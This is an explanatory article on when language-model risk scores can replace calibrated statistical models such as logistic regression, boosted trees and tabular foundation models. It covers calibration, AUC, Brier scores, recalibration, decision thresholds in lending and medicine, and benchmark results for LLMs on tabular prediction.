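# When language models should and should not replace calibrated statistical models in decisions

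## What does a decision need from a risk score?

A risk score is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability of an outcome in a particular case, such as a borrower defaulting or a patient returning to hospital within 30 days. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use these scores to decide whom to lend to, what premium to charge and which files to examine. The scores usually come from a statistical model fitted to past cases with known outcomes. Language models can now produce a number of the same form from a written description of the case, often without any such past cases. Whether that number can replace the statistical model's score depends a good deal on how it is used. A score that is adequate for choosing which files to examine first may lead to losses when it is used to set prices.

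### The models and the numbers they produce

Logistic regression is the plainest of the statistical models. It multiplies each fact about the case (income, age, missed payments) by a weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

Fitting means finding the weights that make the known outcomes as probable as possible. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the case, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They can pick up thresholds and combinations of factors that a weighted sum misses.

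A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given any text, it computes a probability for every token that could follow. To get a risk score, someone describes the case in words and asks the model about the outcome. The prediction is zero-shot if the prompt contains no labelled cases from the task. The model's probability that a piece of text comes next need not equal the rate at which borrowers of this kind default.

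Three common ways to get a number out of a language model are token probabilities, stated probabilities, and agreement among repeated answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) groups the research the same way.

Token probabilities lie closest to how the network works. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, turned US census survey records into short descriptions of a person, asked whether that person earned more than $50,000, and offered two answers, A and B. The score is the weight on one letter as a share of the weight on both:

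$$r = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}$$

If the network assigns probability 0.06 to A, 0.54 to B and the remainder to other tokens, r is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10. Because language models tend to favour one position in a list of options, Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. The method requires token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

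A stated probability needs no such access, since the model simply writes the number out. The standard prompt in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a patient, asks for the probability of a clinical outcome, and demands exactly two lines, one for "No" and one for "Yes", each with a number between 0 and 1. It is also possible to combine the two methods. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the model's number with "0." and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next, then averages over them:

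$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

If the digit 0 has probability 0.7 and the digit 1 has probability 0.3, c is 0.08. The formula never gives a value below 0.05, which is a nuisance when most risks are small.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and use the share of answers that predict the outcome as the risk score. Four answers can give only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and if the long-run share is 10%, it takes about 900 answers to bring the standard error down to one percentage point. A more serious problem is that repetition measures how much the answers vary, which is different from how uncertain the outcome is. If a borrower's default risk is 15%, the best single guess is "will repay", and if the model makes that guess every time, the share of answers that predict default is 0.

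The probability a language model assigns to an answer's tokens depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept the answers of five open models to factual questions fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had produced them. These scores measure confidence that an answer is correct, while a lender needs the risk of a future event. A risk score read from tokens still depends on the wording in the same way. The prompt is therefore part of the scoring method, and changing it produces a new score that has to be checked.

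### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two quite separate respects. Discrimination is how well it ranks cases, and the usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading: the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher score than a random case without it,

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid y_i = 1,\ y_j = 0)$$

where s is the score, y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, and ties count as half. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had scores of 0.30 and 0.08, and three who repaid had 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Of the six possible pairs, five are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score that carries no information gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

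AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but every patient would appear safe.

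Calibration is agreement between the scores and what happens. Of the cases with a score of 0.2, about 20% should have the outcome, and likewise at every other value r:

$$P(Y=1 \mid s=r) = r$$

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n cases into groups with similar scores, often ten, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

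$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_m-\bar{s}_m\right|$$

A model can rank people well by risk and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. On the census income task, Cruz and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Scores taken from its token probabilities had an AUC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.24, while scores it stated as numbers had an AUC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.05.

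ECE is dangerous to rely on alone because a forecast that gives every case the average frequency has an ECE of about zero. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 methods, and the one that only predicted the class average ranked first on a metric closely related to ECE. ECE also changes with how the cases are grouped.

### The threshold for a loan

How much calibration matters is easiest to see with money. Take a loan that earns the lender 100 if the borrower repays and loses 900 on default. At a default risk of p, the expected profit is

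$$100(1-p) - 900p = 100 - 1000p$$

A lender that earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default expects to profit only when the probability of default is below 10%. This is the decision threshold, the risk at which the better action changes from lending to refusing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For a yes-or-no choice, the threshold is the cost of refusing a good borrower divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of accepting a bad one, here 100/(100+900).

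The threshold therefore depends on the stakes, not on the data or the model. Van Calster and colleagues make the same calculation for ovarian surgery, where a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable for that decision. A better risk model would not have settled their disagreement, because it was about the harms.

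Suppose a group of applicants has a score of 5% but defaults at a rate of 15%. The lender expects to earn 100 − 50 = 50 on each loan but actually gets 100 − 150 = −50. On a thousand such loans, it loses 50,000 instead of earning 50,000. This can happen even when the scores rank applicants perfectly. If every score is a third of the true risk, the applicants are ranked correctly, but the lender approves everyone whose true risk is between 10% and 30%, all at an expected loss.

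Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, measured how much miscalibration can harm medical decisions. They took a model with an AUC of 0.75 for a condition that 20% of patients have, and shifted its probabilities up or down without changing how it ranked patients. They then computed net benefit, which credits each patient rightly treated and subtracts a penalty, set by the treatment threshold, for each one needlessly treated. At a 10% threshold, the calibrated version scored 0.124 and treating everybody without a model scored 0.111. The version that badly underestimated risk scored 0.037, even though it ranked patients the same way.

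Miscalibration harms a yes-or-no decision only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. A lender that refuses applicants with more than a 10% risk of default will refuse those scored at 30% even if they default at a rate of 45%. The lender needs scores that are well calibrated near 10%. An average such as expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even when scores in that region are badly off, especially if few applicants fall there.

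### The Brier score and the useless model

Because a score can fail in either respect, it is tempting to want one number that covers both. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Its attraction is that it rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty works out as

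$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$$

The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if its average penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also strictly proper. The absolute difference between p and y is not proper, because its expected value is lowest at p = 0 for any q below one half. A forecaster facing a 15% risk would therefore get the lowest expected penalty by reporting zero.

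The first term of that formula, q(1−q), is small when the outcome is rare, so every forecast near the average gets a low Brier score. If 4% of borrowers default and a model gives every applicant 0.04, its Brier score is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ECE is zero, and if it predicts "will repay" for everyone, it is right 96% of the time. Yet it cannot tell any two applicants apart, so its AUC is 0.5.

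The remedy is to compare with the constant forecast on the same cases, which Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, recommends. Weather forecasters do this with the Brier skill score, as in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026):

$$\text{BSS} = 1-\frac{\text{BS}}{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}$$

where ȳ is the observed frequency. A model with a Brier score of 0.036 on these borrowers has a skill of about 0.06, a modest improvement on knowing only the average. Hoessly adds a caution in the other direction: if the borrowers' true risks really are all close to 4%, even perfect predictions score near 0.0384. For the same reason Brier scores from different populations are not comparable.

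Even when two models are compared on the same population, the Brier score can favor the one that is worse for a particular decision. It penalizes a risk estimate that is ten points too high as much as one that is ten points too low, although these errors have very different consequences at a low decision threshold. In calculations by Assel and colleagues, the model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than the one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154) but a higher net benefit at the 10% threshold (0.116 against 0.099).

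### What recalibration can repair

If a score ranks cases well but its probabilities are off, recalibration is an easy fix that leaves the original model unchanged. It fits a function that maps scores to outcome probabilities, using labelled cases that played no part in building the model.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, A and B, to the raw score f:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{Af+B}}$$

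Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but it needs more data than Platt scaling. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the widely used software library scikit-learn, says it matches or beats Platt scaling from roughly a thousand cases, which would include about forty defaults at a 4% default rate. Temperature scaling divides the model's logit (the logarithm of the odds) by a single parameter, t, which pulls all probabilities towards 0.5 when t is above 1 and pushes them away from 0.5 when t is below 1. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes it as a simple extension of Platt scaling. For a yes-or-no outcome it is more limited than Platt scaling, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and cannot correct a bias that raises or lowers all risks together.

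In the loan example, any method that learns from enough past loans that a score of 5% goes with a default rate of 15% will replace 0.05 with 0.15, and the lender will stop losing an average of 50 on each of these loans. But recalibration uses only the score, so it cannot separate borrowers who have the same one. Suppose half of the group defaults at 3% and half at 27%. Recalibration gives all of them 15%, so the lender refuses them all and forgoes an expected profit of 70 on each borrower in the 3% half. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that no function of the score alone can reduce refinement error, the part of a proper score that reflects how well the risk scores separate cases. Platt and temperature scaling keep the order of the scores exactly, so the AUC does not change. Isotonic regression creates ties, which can change it slightly.

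Recalibration does not always help. In tests by Manokhin and Grønhaug, Platt scaling improved the logarithmic score in 49.8% of cases, and recalibration tended to worsen strong models such as CatBoost, a boosted-tree program. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments and found that recalibration helped standard tabular models little but clearly improved neural networks that classify images. Neither study included language models, whose raw probabilities may well need more correction.

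Recalibration needs labelled cases, so a zero-shot language model that has to be recalibrated needs them too. Those cases must resemble the ones to come, a limitation that the FDA, the US medical regulator, attaches to its own software for measuring calibration. A change in the overall default rate is enough to make the scores wrong. Elkan derives a correction for the case where nothing else has changed, which multiplies the odds of each score by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. If the default rate rises from 4% to 8%, a borrower correctly scored at 6% now has an 11.8% risk of default, and a loan that was worth making no longer is.

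### Ranking, probability or category

Some decisions need only a ranking, provided the cases have similar stakes. A tax office that can examine 200 of 10,000 returns wants the 200 most suspicious, whether the top score is 0.9 or 0.09. The score only has to rank the returns well, so recalibrating it is wasted effort. When stakes differ, ranking the cases correctly requires calibrated probabilities. A bank reviewing payments would rather check one with a 5% chance of losing 10,000 than one with a 50% chance of losing 100, and it has to multiply probability by amount to see which matters more. The tax office also needs calibrated probabilities to decide how many returns to examine, since that depends on whether the next one is likely to be worth the effort.

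Elkan's card-payment example shows why a fixed cut-off doesn't work for payments of different sizes. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the risk of fraud exceeds about 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%, so at a 10% risk it should approve the first and refuse the second.

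Prices depend on the probability most directly, because any error in it changes the amount charged, even an error too small to cross a decision threshold. To break even on a loan that loses 900 on default, the lender must earn 900p/(1−p) from each borrower who repays, where p is the probability of default. That is 47 at a risk of 5% and 159 at 15%.

Many other tasks need only a category, such as which department should receive a letter, whether a medical note mentions an allergy, or what type of damage a claim describes. The document usually contains the answer, errors in either direction are about equally harmful, and someone can often correct them later. A label is therefore enough, and accuracy is a fair way to evaluate it. But reducing a risk decision to a category causes problems. If a model is asked only whether an applicant will default and always gives the more likely answer, it in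 effect uses a 50% threshold. It would approve a borrower with a 40% risk of default, on whom the lender in the example expects to lose 300.

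## How good are the statistical models that a language model would replace?

A bank or hospital considering a language model for risk scores usually already has a regression or boosted-tree model fitted to its own past cases. These models are hard to outperform on tabular data, and tabular foundation models have raised the standard further since 2023. How each kind of model produces its probabilities explains why they often match observed frequencies and when they stop matching.

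### How gradient boosting fits trees to errors

If 40 of 1,000 past borrowers defaulted, boosting starts by giving everyone the same score, 4%, which is ln(0.04/0.96) = −3.18 on the log-odds scale. It then computes each borrower's residual, y − p, which is 0.96 for those who defaulted and −0.04 for those who repaid.

Next, the program searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates positive residuals from negative ones. Suppose that question is whether the borrower missed a payment last year. Of the 100 who did, 16 defaulted, and of the other 900, 24 did. Each group becomes a leaf of the tree, with the value

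$$w=\frac{\sum(y_i-p_i)}{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For the 100 borrowers with a missed payment, the adjustment is 12/3.84 = 3.1. Adding all of it to their log-odds would raise their score to 49%, but only 16% of them defaulted. The program therefore adds only a fraction of it, often 0.1, called the learning rate. At 0.1, their score rises to 5.4%, and everyone else's falls to 3.9%.

Large residuals remain, so the program fits a second tree to them, then a third, and so on for perhaps several hundred trees. In practice, each tree splits the cases several times in a row, which lets boosting capture combinations, such as a missed payment mattering more when income is low. Developers usually track the logarithmic score on held-out cases and stop adding trees when it no longer improves. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the most widely used boosting programs.

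### How a GLM prices insurance claims

Insurers need the expected number of claims on a policy, and some policies run for only part of a year. A Poisson GLM with a log link handles both:

$$\ln E[N_i]=\ln e_i+\beta_0+\beta_1x_{i1}+\dots+\beta_kx_{ik}$$

Here N is the number of claims and e is the exposure, the fraction of a year for which the policy was in force. The weights add on the log scale, so their effects multiply on the ordinary scale. Suppose the base rate is 0.08 claims a year, young drivers have a factor of 1.6 and city drivers have a factor of 1.25. A young city driver then has an expected 0.16 claims a year, or 0.08 on a six-month policy. Anyone can check by hand that, if the average claim costs 2,500, the insurer needs 200 from that policy to cover claims, before expenses.

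Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood, without a penalty on their size, has a useful consequence. At the best weights,

$$\sum_i(N_i-\mu_i)\,x_{ij}=0$$

for every factor j, where μ is the predicted number of claims. If x is 1 for city drivers and 0 for others, the predicted claims of city drivers add up to exactly the number they made. Logistic regression has the same property for yes-or-no outcomes. The guarantee covers only the data used for fitting and only groups with their own term in the model, so young city drivers as a group could still be mispriced. A boosted model that stops early has no such guarantee.

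### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that its developers train once, on many tables, and that then predicts for a new table without any change to its weights. The training tables are often synthetic. *TabFM* (Kong, Ilan and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Google's model of that name. A program draws a random graph of variables, computes each variable from its parents in the graph through random functions, and turns some of the variables into columns and outcomes. It then hides the outcomes of some rows, and the network learns to predict them. The first of three training stages in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 64 tables per step for 500,000 steps, or about 32 million tables.

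To score a new case, the network takes in the labelled rows of the real table together with that case and returns a probability in one pass. In effect, it approximates

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\phi)\,p(\phi\mid D)\,d\phi$$

where D is the set of labelled rows and φ is a process that could have generated them. The prediction is an average over all such processes, weighted by how plausible the labelled rows make each one. Classifiers of this kind train on the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so training pushes the probabilities towards the true ones on synthetic tables. Angebault, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, note that this carries over to a real table only as far as it resembles the synthetic ones.

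These are not language models. Most were trained without text and work on numbers and category codes, so they treat a column of incomes like any other column of numbers. Some newer versions accept text columns. Kong and colleagues call TabFM "zero-shot" because it needs no refitting, but it still needs labelled cases from the task, which a zero-shot language model does not. Giving a language model a table's rows as sentences is a different method.

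The size limits have risen quickly. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), the first TabPFN supported 1,000 rows and 100 columns, TabPFN-3 a million rows and 2,000 columns, and TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, raised the column limit to 6,000. TabFM was pretrained on tables of up to 16,384 rows and 100 columns. For larger tables, the network has to generalise beyond those sizes or use a sample of the rows.

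### Which models lead on tables

TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 datasets, and it ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. A random forest (an average of many separately grown trees) with default settings has a rating of 1000. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains the scale: a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about 91% of comparisons. Jäger and colleagues reported these ratings in September 2026:

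| Model | All 51 datasets | 500–10,000 training rows | 10,000–100,000 training rows | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1796 | 2293 | 0.44 |
| TabFM | 1780 | 1753 | 1986 | 7.00 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1611 | 1788 | 0.38 |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 1553 | 1689 | 0.13 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 1474 | 1455 | 1608 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1404 | 1372 | 1572 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1394 | 1349 | 1600 | 0.34 |
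| XGBoost, tuned | 1352 | 1311 | 1534 | 1.69 |
| CatBoost, default | 1355 | 1305 | 1572 | 0.02 |

RealMLP is a conventional neural network for tables. "Tuned" means that the testers tried many settings and combined the resulting models. The first four models, which are foundation models with default settings, beat every tuned tree model and neural network. TabPFN-3's lead of 237 points over tuned CatBoost implies that it wins about 80% of comparisons between the two.

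On the official TabArena leaderboard of 16 November 2026, Angebault and colleagues found that LimiX-2 scored 1998, Kumo-Tabular scored 1971 and their own model, Seldon, came fourth with 1904. All three are tabular foundation models. Most of these reports come from the models' developers, and some of TabArena's maintainers work at Prior Labs, which makes TabPFN. But rival teams get broadly the same ordering on the same datasets.

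TabPFN-3.5 leads tuned CatBoost by about nine percentage points on both the smaller and the larger tables in TabArena, measured by how much a model would have to cut its error to match the best model on each dataset. That figure is 9.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 18.2% for CatBoost on the smaller tables, and 2.1% and 10.9% on the larger ones. TabPFN-3.5's Elo lead grows from 447 points on the smaller tables to 693 on the larger ones, but Elo counts wins and ignores their size. Larger datasets probably just make the better model win more consistently.

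TabArena also has only two datasets with more than 100,000 rows, while a large insurer or card issuer may have millions. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) built BeyondArena, a harder benchmark of 142 datasets, 27 of which have more than 100,000 rows. In *Beyond IID*, they found that foundation models were competitive up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned trees and neural networks beat them on larger tables. The foundation models also did relatively worse on grouped data, where the test cases come from, say, a hospital that is absent from the training data. Those results date from June, before TabPFN-3.5, which ranks first on the benchmark overall. Jäger and colleagues still found that tuned neural networks beat TabPFN-3.5 on large and grouped data.

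### Calibration has to be fitted and checked

A high place on TabArena says nothing about calibration for yes-or-no outcomes, because the benchmark scores those by AUC.

Boosted trees can give probabilities that are too moderate if the model has too few trees, and too extreme if it has too many. In the example above, a model stopped after one tree would give 5.4% to a group that defaults at 16%. Developers also often give extra weight to rare outcomes during fitting, which inflates every score unless they correct for it afterwards.

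Berta and colleagues' CalArena benchmark compared correction methods with each other and with no correction, using Brier scores on new cases. Across 832 experiments with older kinds of models, mostly regressions and trees, the uncorrected scores beat about half of the corrections, and even the best correction beat only about 60% of its rivals. Across 314 experiments with newer models, including tabular foundation models, the best three corrections, all of which fit smooth curves, beat over 70% of their rivals, and the uncorrected scores beat fewer than half. Methods that sort scores into bins often did worse than no correction, although they scored well on expected calibration error (ECE).

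Purucker and colleagues got a more favourable result for recalibration on outcomes with several categories. Recalibration improved the logarithmic score of nine of their eleven models, including all three boosted-tree programs, and worsened it for RealMLP and TabPFN-2.6. It is sensible to try a smooth correction on held-out cases and keep it if it improves a proper score.

Medical researchers often describe calibration with two numbers, found by regressing the outcome on the model's own log-odds:

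$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too spread out, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together.

Ko, French and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism*, used this method on models that predict blood clots in hospital patients. They fitted the models to 132,330 stays at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from 2018 to 2020 and tested them on 62,546 later stays. The last column, calculated from their intercepts and slopes, gives the actual risk of patients whom the model scored at 2%, the level at which the researchers would consider preventive treatment.

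| Model | AUC | Slope | Intercept | Actual risk at a score of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.894 | 0.983 | 0.201 | 2.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.893 | 0.971 | 0.191 | 2.7% |
| Random forest | 0.886 | 0.951 | 0.112 | 2.7% |
| Neural network | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.162 | 3.7% |

The models have nearly equal AUCs, and their Brier scores range from 0.0122 to 0.0124. At the 2% threshold, however, logistic regression identified 69% of the patients who went on to develop a clot, while the neural network identified 64%. Logistic regression, the oldest of these methods, was at least as good as any of the others on a task with many cases and well-known risk factors.

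### When the population changes

All four models in that study underestimated risk, probably because the patients had changed. Clots occurred in 0.9% of stays in the first period and 1.4% in the second. If only the base rate had moved, Elkan's correction would multiply the odds of every score by about 1.55. At a score of 2%, the odds from logistic regression had to be multiplied by only about 1.31, which suggests its predictors already accounted for part of the rise. Trauma admissions, for example, went from 1.9% of stays to 7.5%.

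Other clinical comparisons disagree about which type of model stays best calibrated on new patients. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that tested models on later patients or at other hospitals. In a Japanese study of about 75,000 hospital admissions, logistic regression kept a calibration slope near 1 on later patients, while the slopes of boosted trees and random forests fell to between 0.88 and 0.93. Among dialysis patients, boosted trees did better, with a slope of 1.15 against 1.57 for logistic regression. In a Colombian study, a penalised logistic regression had a slope of 12.2, so its predictions varied far less than the real risks. The review did not grade study quality, and some studies were small, but the results make it hard to call any type of model calibrated in general. Alabi and colleagues suggest accepting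 a model only if its slope on new patients is between 0.90 and 1.10, a range the Vanderbilt neural network narrowly misses.

A decision tree whose highest income split is at 80,000 treats all incomes above that the same, so inflation can push many applicants into a leaf fitted to a few rich ones. A regression extends its trend beyond the data, which may work better or much worse.

Testing has to reflect this. Purucker and colleagues give the example of two people with the same payment records. One wants to find past frauds in the archive and can fairly test a model on a random sample of it. The other wants to block new frauds and has to test on payments made after the training data ends, because a random sample would overstate the model's performance. A tabular foundation model can be updated simply by replacing old labelled rows with recent ones, but the recent outcomes must already be known,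 which takes time for a two-year loan.

### What a prediction costs

A GLM needs a few additions and one exponential, so it takes negligible computation. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 milliseconds for CatBoost on a single processor core. Foundation models took from 151 milliseconds (TabICLv2) to 1,275 milliseconds on a graphics processor. According to the paper, a fraud check has to return a result in under 2 milliseconds.

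The gap is much smaller when cases arrive in bulk. TabPFN-3.5 took 0.44 seconds for 1,000 rows, or under half a millisecond each, though on a large graphics processor. It can also store its work on the labelled rows for reuse. The remaining gap hardly matters for a monthly review of a loan book. TabPFN-3.5 saves time in preparation, since tuning CatBoost on TabArena took about 1,350 seconds per 1,000 training rows.

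Tanna and colleagues also tried to get both advantages by training XGBoost to imitate a foundation model's probabilities. When the foundation model scores a training case, that case must be left out of its labelled rows, or it returns the known answer. Across 153 datasets, TabICLv2 had an average AUC of 0.908, the XGBoost copy 0.882 and an untuned CatBoost 0.876. The copy took 1.9 milliseconds, and tree-based copies stayed within about 0.01 of the original's ECE. Most of the small gain over CatBoost came from tables with 21 columns or fewer. On a table with 1,558 columns, the copy had an AUC of 0.950 and CatBoost 0.978.

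## How well do language models predict from rows of a table?

A boosted tree learns from past loans that low incomes go with defaults, and it would learn this equally well if the income column were renamed "x7". A language model already has some general information about incomes and defaults, but it has to receive the table as text. How well it predicts depends on how useful that information is for the task and how much it can learn from labelled rows in the prompt.

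### From a table to a prompt

The usual method is to write out each row with its column names. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues built TabLens, a benchmark of 99 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, and compared five ways of writing out the rows in *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026). The simplest produces text such as "age = 39, education = Bachelor, gain = 2174". Another replaces the names with x1, x2 and x3, and others use a Markdown or HTML table. The prompt also describes the task and what the answers 0 and 1 mean. Any labelled cases go before the new row, each with its answer.

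Writing a table row as sentences instead of a list has little effect on prediction error. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (Ding, 2026) pooled tests by 126 graduate students, who ran two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, on 18 public tables. The median change in error was 0.003.

The labelled rows in such a prompt show the model which values go with which outcome, while names and descriptions let it use what it learned in training about subjects such as diabetes or debt. Experimenters can test how well the model learns from the rows by hiding the names, and how well it uses background knowledge by leaving out the labelled rows.

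### Learning from labelled rows alone

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, on tables with the column names replaced by numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Claude received the training rows, their labels and the test rows in three files, and had to return a class for every test row in a single answer, without tools. The researchers started with 19 small datasets and kept 11, excluding those that Claude seemed to have memorised and those on which no method learned anything. They also ran eight classical methods, including logistic regression, gradient boosting and nearest neighbours, on the same splits.

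To average across datasets, they rescaled accuracy:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{acc}_{\text{majority}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{best}}-\text{acc}_{\text{majority}}}$$

Claude averaged about 0.42 on a scale where always predicting the most common class scores 0 and the best classical method on the original data scores 1.

Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five possible explanations for this. One was that the classes overlap too much, so they moved one class away from the other in steps until a clear gap separated them. By the end, every classical method solved the task. Claude improved the least, getting only about 40% of the way from always guessing the majority class to full accuracy.

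Another possible explanation was that a language model loses track of columns when a table is given as lines of text. A test of this added the answer as an extra column among up to 60 others. Claude found and copied it almost without error, so it can read a column.

Rounding decimals to one, four or eight places made no difference, even though long numbers might be hard for a model that reads text in fragments. Asking for fewer predictions at a time didn't help either. The score was 0.422 when Claude classified all the test rows at once, 0.412 with half of them and 0.407 with a quarter.

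That left the number of columns. They replaced the columns of each table with d new ones, each a random weighted sum of all the originals:

$$z_j=\sum_{k} R_{jk}\,x_k,\qquad j=1,\dots,d$$

The number of columns, d, ranged from 1 to the original number. A larger d preserves more of the information, so a method that learns from the data should improve or at least hold steady, and all eight classical methods did. Claude's score on the rescaled measure fell by about 0.009 for each added column. The trend is noisy (a correlation of −0.21), but from about 16 columns onward Claude did no better on most of the datasets than always guessing the most common class.

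A second version of the test rules out the explanation that wide tables are just harder. Garnelo and Czarnecki took 20 artificial problems with only two columns, such as spirals and checkerboards, and spread each over as many as 64 columns by the same kind of mixing, which added no new information. The classical methods' scores stayed level or improved, but Claude's still fell quickly.

With two columns, Claude predicts much like distance-based methods. Given 60 labelled points and asked to label a grid of 400 others, it agreed on 91.6% of the grid with a Gaussian process, which labels a point according to the labelled points near it. It agreed on 91.0% with a method that copies the label of the single nearest point. Qwen3-235B, a large open Chinese model, also behaved most like these methods.

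On the real tables, the closest of 252 classical models matched only 64.8% of Claude's predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki tested whether Claude follows an ordinary method but predicts the majority class more often as the number of columns grows. They simulated this for every classical model and tuned the rate of majority-class predictions to fit, but agreement rose by at most 0.64 percentage points. They don't know what Claude is doing on wide tables. Claude's own account helps little, since its predictions and the rule it stated both fitted the true pattern in only 6 of the 20 two-column problems.

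Putting whole tables in a prompt is also expensive. The paper reports two totals for one run of all its experiments at $5 per million input tokens, $836 in the text and $941 in the itemised list, and its tables had at most 1,372 rows. A table with 100,000 rows and 20 numeric columns has two million values, or about 16 million tokens at about eight tokens per value, while Claude accepts about one million. If the table did fit, each attempt would cost about $80, and the paper's 25 splits would cost about $2,000.

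Garnelo works for Fundamental, a company that makes tabular foundation models, and both authors wrote its white paper on them, so the result favors their commercial interests. The choice of test matters more than the affiliation. A language model with tools could write a few lines of code to fit a logistic regression, though the score would then come from the regression. The main results also rest on one model, small tables and the accuracy of class labels, which doesn't measure the quality of risk scores. Within those limits, the finding on columns looks solid because the artificial problems change only the number of columns. It applies to a language model that has to learn everything from the rows, the setting where one would expect it to be weakest.

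### What background knowledge is worth

Grushina and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the language models' prompts named the columns and described the task but contained no labelled rows. They compared the language models with TabPFN-3 Plus, a tabular foundation model given 16 labelled rows. They used 24 well-known datasets and eight published after October 2024, later than the training data of all the language models except possibly GLM-4.7 Flash. The figures are average AUCs.

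| Model | Labelled rows | 24 established datasets | 8 new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0.731 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0.699 | 0.657 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.689 | 0.657 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0 | 0.667 | 0.607 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | 16 | 0.736 | 0.693 |

GPT-4o mini nearly matches the fitted model on the established datasets. The size of the gap across all 32 datasets is unclear because the paper's table gives 0.722 for GPT-4o mini and 0.732 for TabPFN, while its text gives 0.712 and 0.753. The language models tested are small or old, and a stronger one might do better.

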